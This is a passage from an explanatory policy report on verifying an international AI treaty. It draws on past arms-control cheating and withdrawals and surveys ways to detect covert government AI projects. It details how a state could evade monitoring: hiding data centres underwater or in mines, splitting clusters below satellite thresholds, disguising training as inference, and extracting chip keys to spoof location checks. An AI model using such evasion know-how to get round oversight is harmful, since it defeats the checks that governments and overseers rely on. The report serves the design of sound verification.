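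By this measure, a freeze on AI would be very deep. Ten more years of growth at the recent pace would make the leading AI supercomputers about 10,000 times as powerful, and a government that kept a ten-year freeze would give up nearly all of that growth. The freeze would be shallower if leaders were frightened enough to slow down without an agreement.

The best attempt to separate a treaty's effect from what its members already wanted is a 2016 study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu. They estimated how likely each country was to join, then compared members with non-members that were similarly likely to join. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, they put the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. At those rates, about 11% of members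 and half of non-members would pursue nuclear weapons within ten years.

Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed thirteen statistical studies. Six linked the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no clear link. CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's own estimate strong evidence but points out that governments hide their desire for nuclear weapons, so statistical matching cannot fully account for it.

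### How cheats came to light

These are some of the best-known violations. The dates are approximate, and each end date marks the first strong evidence or public accusation from outside.

| Treaty | Violator | Hidden | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iraq | 1981–1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Iran | 1985–2002 | An exile group named a secret site |
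| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | North Korea | 1989–1992 | Inspectors' measurements |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Soviet Union | 1975–1989 | A defector |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Russia | 2008–2014 | American intelligence on missile tests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Syria | 2013–2017 | It used the weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | Chinese foam factories | 2012–2018 | Air samples |

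Five of the seven cheats in the table lasted about six years or longer, and the table omits any that nobody has found. Nuclear inspectors had time to find cheating because making bomb material is slow. Iraq, for example, still had no bomb after ten years. A covert AI project with enough chips might need only months, so detection this slow would come much too late.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them and forbade its other members to make any. More than 180 states have accepted that ban. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, cites a count of seven members that pursued the bomb: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None of them acquired a bomb while still in the treaty.

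Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally checked the nuclear material that states declared, and nobody is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth from a site under full inspections. States that cheated built secret sites instead. Iraq ran its weapons programme in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited regularly, and the IAEA also failed to notice secret facilities in Iran, Libya and Syria.

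After the Gulf War exposed Iraq's nuclear programme, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in a country. Baker found no known case of a state trying to build or run a secret plant for making bomb material while under the protocol. The one partial exception is Iran, where inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites. This record is encouraging, but few states have tested the protocol.

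Governments' response to that discovery was slow and divided. The IAEA's board did not find Iran in breach of its obligations until June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the board reported Iran to the Council only in September 2026; Russia, China and Niger voted against, and Russia and China can veto any action there. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors have not returned to the bombed plants since the attacks. In a confidential report in November, the IAEA said it did not know exactly where another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, was, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*.

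The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or stockpiling germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and secretly expanded its own programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian drug industry. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

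This case gives reason to doubt that insiders would quickly expose a covert AI project, since so many people kept the secret for fourteen years. It also shows how distrust can sustain cheating. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues didn't believe the United States had closed its own programme, although it had.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Scher and colleagues note that its members declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them. By July 2023 they had also destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes of chemicals. But states could still break the treaty with weapons they had not declared. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals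 but kept some back or made more, and in April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators blamed the Syrian government that October. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate, and Syria did not lose its vote in the treaty's organisation until 2021.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. But no challenge inspection has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). MIRI's draft AI agreement would make inspections much harder to start, because both the United States and China would have to approve each one.

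The Montreal Protocol bans chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. Twenty-four countries negotiated it in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. But in 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had risen by about 25% since 2012. Environmental investigators found Chinese foam makers using it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Scientists then used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

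The CFC-11 violation was unusually easy to trace and stop. The gas drifts across borders, where foreign scientists can measure it without permission. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable. The Chinese government also gained little from a few factories making cheaper foam, and it would have much more reason to protect a company secretly building a powerful AI.

### Leaving openly

Some states abandon or suspend arms treaties openly. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after Russia had violated it, as the Dutch think tank HCSS (2024) recounts. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Russia said it would keep to the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, but inspections had already stopped. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two presidents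 had used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. The treaty requires a departing state to give three months' notice and explain the "extraordinary events" behind its decision. North Korea gave notice in 1993, after inspectors had caught it making a false declaration, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving immediately, arguing that only one day of notice remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. The United Nations still does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), but this has not affected North Korea's arsenal.

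Iran could be the next country to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports that the clerical body that appoints Iran's Supreme Leader asked the authorities on 12 November 2026 to study leaving the treaty, and that parliament has had a withdrawal bill since March. Iran is still a member and says it does not want nuclear weapons.

No country had left the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines until Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did so in the winter of 2025–26, each after giving the required six months' notice. UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports a Polish politician's argument that there would be mines on Polish soil in any war, and the only question was whether they would all be Russian. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties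 Surge* reports that Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million mines.

Ukraine could not lawfully leave the mine ban treaty, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it declared the treaty "suspended", which Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls unlawful, and it has continued to make and lay mines. The clause meant to bind members in wartime did not stop a government that thought its survival was at stake.

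The problem for all six countries was that Russia had never joined the ban and was using mines heavily. An AI agreement without China or the United States would put its members in a similar position. If both joined, a smaller holdout would matter less, at least until it could get enough chips. Still, the landmine ban has 162 members, three of which joined recently. In 1999, mines were killing or injuring about 25,000 people a year, according to Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*. Human Rights Watch puts the figure for 2025 at at least 6,929, although mine clearance and the end of several wars probably account for much of the fall.

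How much notice an AI agreement should require before a member withdraws depends on whom the notice is meant to protect. Finke recommends four months, because a state outside the agreement might acquire chips and catch up, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Four months is fairly short by past standards, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. MIRI's twelve months would protect the remaining parties better, but it would also delay the withdrawal of a member that had good reason to fear an outsider.

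### Which bans lasted

People often credit a ban's success to outside checks, cheap substitutes, low military value and a small number of producers. The table gives rough ratings.

| | Outside checks | Cheap substitute | Military value | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong since the 1990s | An ally's protection, for some | Very high | Few states |
| Biological weapons | None | Other weapons | Disputed | Many states |
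| Chemical weapons | Strong at declared sites | Explosives | Low against protected troops | Many states |
| CFCs | Trade records, air samples | Yes | None | Few firms at first |
| Landmines | Mostly self-reporting | Partial | High on a threatened border | Almost anyone |
| Frontier AI | Feasible for chips, but untried | Partial | Potentially very high | Few, while training needs many advanced chips |

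Five past bans are too few to show which feature matters most. Inspections seem mainly to affect secret cheating, since the ban without inspectors had the largest secret programme. But better inspections would not have kept Poland or Finland in the landmine treaty, which they left because the military value of mines had changed.

Governments can also disagree about a weapon's military value. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought them of little use, while Soviet leaders went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments could disagree about superintelligence in the same way.

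Most countries have gone without nuclear weapons despite their enormous value. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require the five nuclear powers to give theirs up by any date, and many of the other members relied on one of those powers for protection. An AI agreement would have to restrain the two leading AI powers as well as everyone else. In that respect it would be closer to New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Washington and Moscow largely obeyed for over a decade and then let lapse.

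The ozone treaty was easier because chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in emissions came before the protocol was ratified. According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, some analysts call the ozone problem "benign" for Europe because its members' interests were so close. MIRI's draft agreement offers a partial substitute by letting companies run existing AI models and build narrow ones. That might be enough for a hospital, but probably not for a military that suspects an enemy is training a smarter model.

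Compared with earlier bans, a ban on AI would benefit most from the small number of producers. The most advanced AI chips still depend on a handful of companies, whereas Ukraine can make landmines with 3D printers. But this would mainly help governments restrict new chips. Millions have already been sold to many owners, and governments would have to find those chips to enforce a ban.

### Baker's case for qualified optimism

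Baker's study, done mostly while Baker was a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, examines whether inspectors could check compliance with rules on AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. It assumes the chips would contain mechanisms to help, such as an activity log that would show signs of any tampering. For each likely objection, Baker looks for a nuclear case in which governments accepted something at least as difficult.

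Earlier arms control agreements dealt with secrecy surprisingly well. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though this information would help an enemy plan an attack. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about the same as inspecting nuclear facilities, or less.

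Nuclear verification worked, and Baker concludes that AI verification could become about as hard, but only after two kinds of preparation. Engineers would first have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data. Governments would also have to set up a limited inspection system early, with enough legal flexibility to expand it quickly. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors started with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities and only later gained the power to look for hidden ones.

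Nuclear inspection suggests roughly what a mature system can do. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion, roughly the 95% needed in the earlier example of a government that wanted dominance. Its methods for finding hidden sites are less thorough and depend mainly on tips from national intelligence services. Resolving doubts also takes a long time. In its report for 2021, the agency was still assessing whether 60 of the 132 states under its strongest agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

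This is a good answer to people who say that no rival would ever let inspectors near its most sensitive machines, but it is weaker on timing. Governments accepted the Additional Protocol because Iraq had come close to a bomb and then lost a war, which left time to repair the inspection system. With AI, the first big failure of inspection might leave no time to repair it. Baker also sets aside other reasons negotiations might fail, including a lack of political will.

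### Why AI may be harder to ban

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and lists the differences that critics point to. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and progress is fast and unpredictable.

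The main weakness in comparing AI with previously banned technologies is that AI is more useful. Few people outside armies want nerve gas, and refrigerators work without CFCs. A ban on stronger AI would deny companies and patients things they wanted, and the perceived losses would grow each year as people imagined what the next model could have done. Nuclear energy is useful too, and the NPT offered its members help with civilian reactors in return for inspections. But countries can get electricity in other ways, and a reactor doesn't become a bomb when its owner runs it for longer. Data centres have no similar natural barrier between permitted and forbidden work.

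Critics are also right that AI can spread more easily than nuclear weapons. A spy who steals a bomb design still has to get plutonium or enriched uranium, but one who copies a model's weights has a finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Research ideas leak as well. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got inside the Manhattan Project, and argues that even security at that level would not keep key AI ideas from rivals for long. The comparison with uranium works better for models that nobody has trained yet, because someone who steals an idea still needs a great many chips to train a model with it.

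Another objection, made in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), is that there is no test for whether an AI system will cause harm comparable to the tests used to verify missile treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could tell one type of missile from another by the neutrons it gave off, and experts on both sides could check the result. The lack of such a test for AI is a more serious problem for Plan A's capability ceiling than for MIRI's limits on compute, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity much as they count missiles.

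Hatz replies to critics of such comparisons that they can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because we can also learn from failures. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Friedman expects Beijing to object to a similar AI deal.

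Institutions also take time to build. IAEA inspectors were checking research reactors in the early 1960s, but the agency did not adopt the Additional Protocol until 1997. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear system still has significant gaps after decades of work, and that AI's rapid progress leaves governments less time to build an equivalent.

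## How a secret government project could be detected

Nuclear inspectors have done well at monitoring declared sites but badly at finding hidden ones. Inspectors of an AI agreement would likewise have to find undeclared data centres and check that declared ones did only what the agreement allowed. A government that decides to cheat can choose whichever route looks safer, so the system is about as good as its weakest part, as Baker and four colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

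### What satellites can see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs big cooling machines. Most of these stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI has used such images to build a public database of the world's largest AI data centres, which now covers 96 sites.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the analysts distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by looking for three features together: cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings they found to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Once they have identified a site, they count and measure the fans to estimate how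 much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the site's power and number of chips.

The results are rough but useful. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so a site it puts at 100 MW probably uses between 70 and 140 MW. The cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, but where the analysts had other figures to compare, its results were 77% to 118% of them. Misidentified equipment causes worse errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which is implausibly high for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

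On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is probably missing because the analysts concentrate on the biggest sites and on the United States, rather than because anyone hid it. But the analysts also depend on news reports, building permits and company statements, which a covert project would not supply. The database therefore shows how much a research group can find with public sources when hardly anyone is hiding. Intelligence agencies have better cameras and many other sources, but a government running a secret project would know about the cameras and could try to hide from them.

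*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that big needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site a tenth of that size can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10 MW figure comes from a single test, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. None of the sites was disguised. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government actively trying to hide a site could conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger site would be difficult to hide.

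### The power draw of 100,000 hidden chips

If a government hid 100,000 H100s, the chips alone would draw 70 MW, at 700 watts each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that the rest of the servers and the network between them would raise this to about 150 MW, and allows up to 200 MW for denser hardware.

Newer chips do more work per watt. At four of the largest sites in Epoch AI's database, the computing equipment needs between 81 and 127 MW for every 100,000 H100-equivalents. A whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much power as its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so the range for whole sites is 105–165 MW. 150 MW is therefore a reasonable estimate for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and many ordinary electricity customers use that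 much.

| Load | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| Hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents | 105–200 MW |
| 150,000 American homes | 150 MW |
| Aluminium smelter making 100,000 tonnes a year | 160 MW |
| Colossus in March 2025 | 300 MW |
| Largest American cryptocurrency mines | up to 500 MW |

China's smelters make more than 40 million tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes about as much power as 400 sites of 150 MW each. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 2.5% of China's average generation, so one 150 MW site would use about 1/8,000 of it.

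Data centres draw power steadily day and night, while most offices and shops use much less after closing time. An investigator with access to the electricity company's records could look for this pattern, but smelters, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines have it too. A cryptocurrency mine is a particularly good disguise because it is also a hall full of chips and fans. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government count of 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A government running a covert project can also tell its electricity companies to keep quiet, or generate the power on site. Foreign observers would then have to rely on what they could see from outside, such as a new substation, a power line or a row of gas turbines.

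At 40% of peak speed, the same site's 100,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^24 FLOP, the top limit in MIRI's draft, in about seven hours. Nobody could detect and stop a training run that short, so the warning would have to come earlier, while the government was collecting the chips and building the site.

### Mines, factories and the seabed

Teague and colleagues studied whether a government could put 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater. This would take 75 to 100 sealed steel pods spread over 2 to 9 hectares of seabed. Satellites probably couldn't detect the heat. If a cluster 100 metres wide released 200 MW into water that mixes to a depth of 10 metres, a current of only 0.17 metres per second would keep the warming below 0.3°C, which is within the sea's natural variation. The pods' transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but a listening buoy would have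 to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to detect them, usually inside the host's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms also hum at these frequencies.

Building such a site would be much harder to hide than running it. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and trackers can follow most of them by their transponders. The site would also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have about one every half hour, and many common repairs involve someone unplugging and reseating a cable. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would do better to use a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians could come and go and the equipment could arrive in normal deliveries.

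Construction is the best time to detect these sites too. Free satellite images can show land being cleared, and archived images let analysts check what stood on a site before the agreement. A government that finished its secret site before signing would avoid much of this risk, since nobody would have been looking for it and a converted factory might leave no visible trace. The inspectors' first search, when a country joins, may therefore be their most important.

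### Suppliers, spies and insiders

A covert project has to buy transformers, chillers, generators, fibre-optic cable and network switches as well as chips. The makers of this equipment keep sales records, and an order for 150 MW of cooling from an unknown company would be worth investigating. Scher and colleagues also suggest sting operations, in which investigators pose as sellers of untracked chips to find out who wants them. Sales records are less useful against a state that makes its own equipment or buys through companies with a plausible need for it.

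Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computer networks and recruit insiders. They don't need the other government's permission, which makes them the obvious way to check for undeclared sites. But they often cannot show their evidence without exposing its source, and countries without strong agencies of their own would have to trust the American or Chinese ones. Those countries might do so anyway, since the American and Chinese governments would have strong reasons to watch each other.

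Any big AI project also involves many people who could expose it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3, and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the builders, electricians and suppliers. If each of 300 insiders independently had a 1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

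The Soviet germ-weapons programme suggests that 1% may be far too high. If it employed 30,000 people for the fourteen years before Pasechnik defected, there was one decisive defection in 420,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would run for about 400 years before anyone revealed it. This is poor evidence for a general rate, because it is a single case from an unusually harsh police state, and foreign governments can now offer defectors more than a safe place to live. Still, a government that picks a small, loyal staff and watches them closely could keep them quiet for long enough. It may also need fewer staff as AI takes over programming and research, though people would still have to build and repair the site.

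### Tracking chips instead of looking for buildings

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden buildings, because the buildings are so hard to find. A cheating government could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 and link the sites for training. If that made the run 30% more expensive, a state could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is below the level at which satellites have worked well for finding such sites.

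A search for buildings would also include too many sites. More than 80% of data centres' electricity goes to work other than AI, and opening every medium-sized data centre to inspectors would expose some that run classified government networks. AI chips, by contrast, are what the agreement restricts, and fewer than 20 plants make the advanced ones. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory, follow it to a declared data centre, and use cameras and surprise counts to check that it stayed there.

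It might also be possible to check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs the answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location. But a government that extracted the key could move the chip elsewhere and leave a small computer at the declared site to answer the questions. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would resist a capable state with physical access.

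They recommend both tracking chips and searching for buildings. They think the building search might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips mattered. Chip tracking works best for chips that haven't been sold yet, but a covert project would probably use chips that went missing earlier. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if every new chip went into a monitored building, inspectors would need to find hidden chips only once, at the start. But they expect this search to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous AI comes to need less compute.

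### Six ways to check declared sites

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. Each could in principle expose both secret sites and forbidden work at declared ones, and they differ enough that no single method of evasion should defeat them all. They are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months perform about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so violations a few times larger than MIRI's top limit could still be too small for these methods to detect.

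Security features in the AI chips would give the most direct evidence. The chip would run only approved system software, which would sign a certificate recording the code and data that went into each model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a small pilot with Anthropic. But similar features have often failed. In 2020, a team that included a graduate student broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The rival government might also suspect the chip's manufacturer of leaving a back door.

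Network taps are separate devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that inspectors can compare it with the work the site declared. Technicians could add simple taps to existing data centres, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require redesigning the hardware around them. Taps are of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the inspectors lack the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a cluster and the outside world at the single link that joins them. This would give inspectors raw evidence about the cluster's work, but the paper does not cover undeclared computers.

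Sensors can also measure electricity use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors would use these readings to estimate how much calculation the chips had done, and check that the declared work accounted for all of it. They would confirm the declarations by re-running randomly chosen pieces on computers they trusted. If 1% of the declared pieces were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one, assuming that a re-run always exposes a fake. Some fakes might pass a re-run, a problem researchers have not fully solved.

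The bigger problem with sensors is their margin of error. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the most powerful site in Epoch AI's database, has computing capacity equal to 1.1 million H100s. If inspectors could account for its work only to within 2%, the unexplained part would equal the work of 22,000 H100s, enough to pass MIRI's top limit in about 31 hours. Sensors would work much better for an agreement that bans only enormous training runs than for one with limits as low as MIRI's.

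The other three layers could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Under a whistleblower programme, employees could see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person, and collect a reward for reporting a lie. The meetings need to be regular because a government could otherwise stop its staff from making contact. Interviews would rely on people contradicting each other or lying unconvincingly. Neither method can show that a site is complying, because the few people who know about a violation may be loyal and keep quiet. National intelligence agencies would do the same work at declared sites as at hidden ones, and would have the same difficulty proving their findings to others.

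Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as only a supplement to these six layers, because a determined government can evade satellites. But putting a data centre underground to do so means hiring more people and specialist firms, some of whom may reveal the project.

### How inspectors could tell training from inference

Most agreements would ban large training runs but let companies keep answering customers' questions. The same chips do both, but the traffic between chips is different. During training, chips repeatedly calculate corrections to the model's weights and must share them. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, one full set of corrections is 200 gigabytes, while a chip answering a question in text sends out a few kilobytes.

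Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to make training impractical without reading anybody's code. Inspectors would let chips communicate quickly within small groups (of 128, for example) but give each group only a very slow link to everything outside it. The link could easily carry text but would be too slow for the corrections in a big training run. They think technicians could do this with small changes to existing equipment, provided inspectors had physical access to keep checking it.

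The limit would not stop all training, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication and a group of 128 chips could still do some training by itself. At 40% of peak speed, the group would pass 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for post-training, in about 23 days. Post-training is also harder to recognise, because much of it involves a model generating answers and learning from the good ones, which looks like inference most of the time.

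Inspectors could also check a site's power use for signs of training, using samples of permitted work to learn what normal inference looks like there. But a government that knew how they judged the patterns could disguise training by adding pointless calculations. Chips that could only run finished models would remove much of the doubt. Some companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train on them, so designers would have to build in the restriction deliberately.

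If none of this convinces inspectors, they can have the chips switched off, as MIRI's draft provides. This is a crude fallback, but confirming that a machine is off is far easier than confirming what it is calculating. A government could use the threat of a shutdown against a rival's companies, so the parties would have to agree in advance on how much doubt would justify one.

### How a government could protect its secrets

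A company's weights, code and training data would prove it innocent, but they are also the files a rival would most like to steal. Baker and colleagues therefore propose having computers check the files and release only the verdict. In one version, the inspecting side supplies and guards a small cluster of machines, so it can trust the results. The host loads its files onto the machines and controls the room around them. It watches the operators, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets out only a short message such as "pass" or "fail".

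Taps and sensors raise a similar worry, because devices that an adversary has attached to a million chips could spy on or sabotage them. Both sides would have to agree on a simple public design, keep the devices off the internet, and take apart a random sample to check that nobody had added anything. When a fixed test isn't enough, human inspectors could work in isolation, or an AI system could investigate and then have its memory erased. Baker and colleagues don't know when AI auditors will be reliable enough.

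An inspection that reported only whether a site was complying would ease the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors would learn little else. But this works only for checking what chips are computing. To find hidden sites, inspectors must search factories, mines and perhaps military bases, and they cannot do that without seeing what else is there.

### How weak signals add up

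No single method seems likely to expose a careful government quickly, but even a small monthly chance of detection adds up over time. Suppose that all the methods together have a 5% chance of exposing a covert project each month, and that the months are independent. The chance of detection is then 46% within one year (1 − 0.95^12) and 71% within two.

A secret project's chances of being exposed in different months are probably not independent, because a disguise that fooled everyone in March will usually still work in April. Suppose that half of all covert projects are careless, with a 9.5% monthly chance of exposure, and half are careful, with a 0.5% chance. The average chance is 5% in the first month, but it falls as the careless projects are caught and a growing share of those left are careful.

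| Time since the project began | Chance of detection if every project faces 5% a month | If half face 9.5% and half face 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 26% | 24% |
| 1 year | 46% | 38% |
| 2 years | 71% | 51% |
| 5 years | 95% | 63% |

In this example, about nine in ten of the projects still undetected after two years are careful ones, and waiting longer exposes few of them. In a real project, the risk of detection also changes over time. It is highest while trucks and builders are coming and going, and may fall sharply once the site is running.

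Using several methods raises the chance of detection in the same way as searching for several months. Six methods that each had an independent 5% chance of detecting a project in a given month would together have a 26% chance each month and a 97% chance over a year. This is the best argument for using all six, but it depends on the methods failing for different reasons. A strong counterintelligence service could thwart whistleblowers, interviewers and foreign spies at once.

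If a breakout takes twelve months and a response takes four, as assumed earlier, a 5% monthly chance of detection gives the other governments a 34% chance of finding the project in time, or 29% if half the projects are careful. Both figures exceed the 17% needed to deter modest cheating but fall far short of the 95% needed to deter a government that expected lasting dominance and did not fear what it was building.

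Breakout time depends on how much compute the dangerous capability requires. If 10^24 FLOP were enough, a site with 100,000 H100s would need only hours once it was built, and nearly all the delay would come from construction. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the chance of detection over that period is 19%. If the capability took 10^27 FLOP, the same site would have to run for more than nine months after it was built. A low limit therefore gives inspectors more time to catch a violator before it has anything dangerous, provided the danger starts well above the limit.

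More sensitive methods would raise the monthly chance of detection, but also the number of false alarms. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW. If each innocent one had a 1% chance of looking suspicious in a given month, inspectors would face about five false alarms a month. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation and then moving, if necessary, to a focused investigation, a temporary pause of the suspect machines and partial penalties. Each step takes time, and a guilty government would delay for as long as the process allowed.

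### What nobody has built yet

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart roughly estimated that inspectors could visit declared data centres, count chips and install cameras almost at once if governments let them in. They also estimated that most of the more discreet methods, which would make it easier for governments to agree, did not exist.

| What inspectors would need | How long it might take |
|---|---|
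| A registry of chips, owners and locations | Less than a year |
| A tamper-proof monitor fitted beside existing chips | One to two years to develop, and another to produce and install |
| New AI chips that can securely report their location | At least two years, and more than another year to replace much of the existing stock |
| Chips that can only run finished models | At least two years, plus time for mass production |
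| Data centres whose hardware both sides trust | Possibly years of joint work |
| Protection of model weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years |

The estimates assume that people are working on the problem, so the time needed does not fall just because years pass. In its March 2026 summary of the same research, MIRI still said that the security of current chips would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a key. Engineers would also have to let hostile experts attack each design before mass production. Baker and colleagues suggest an international competition or tests by intelligence agencies.

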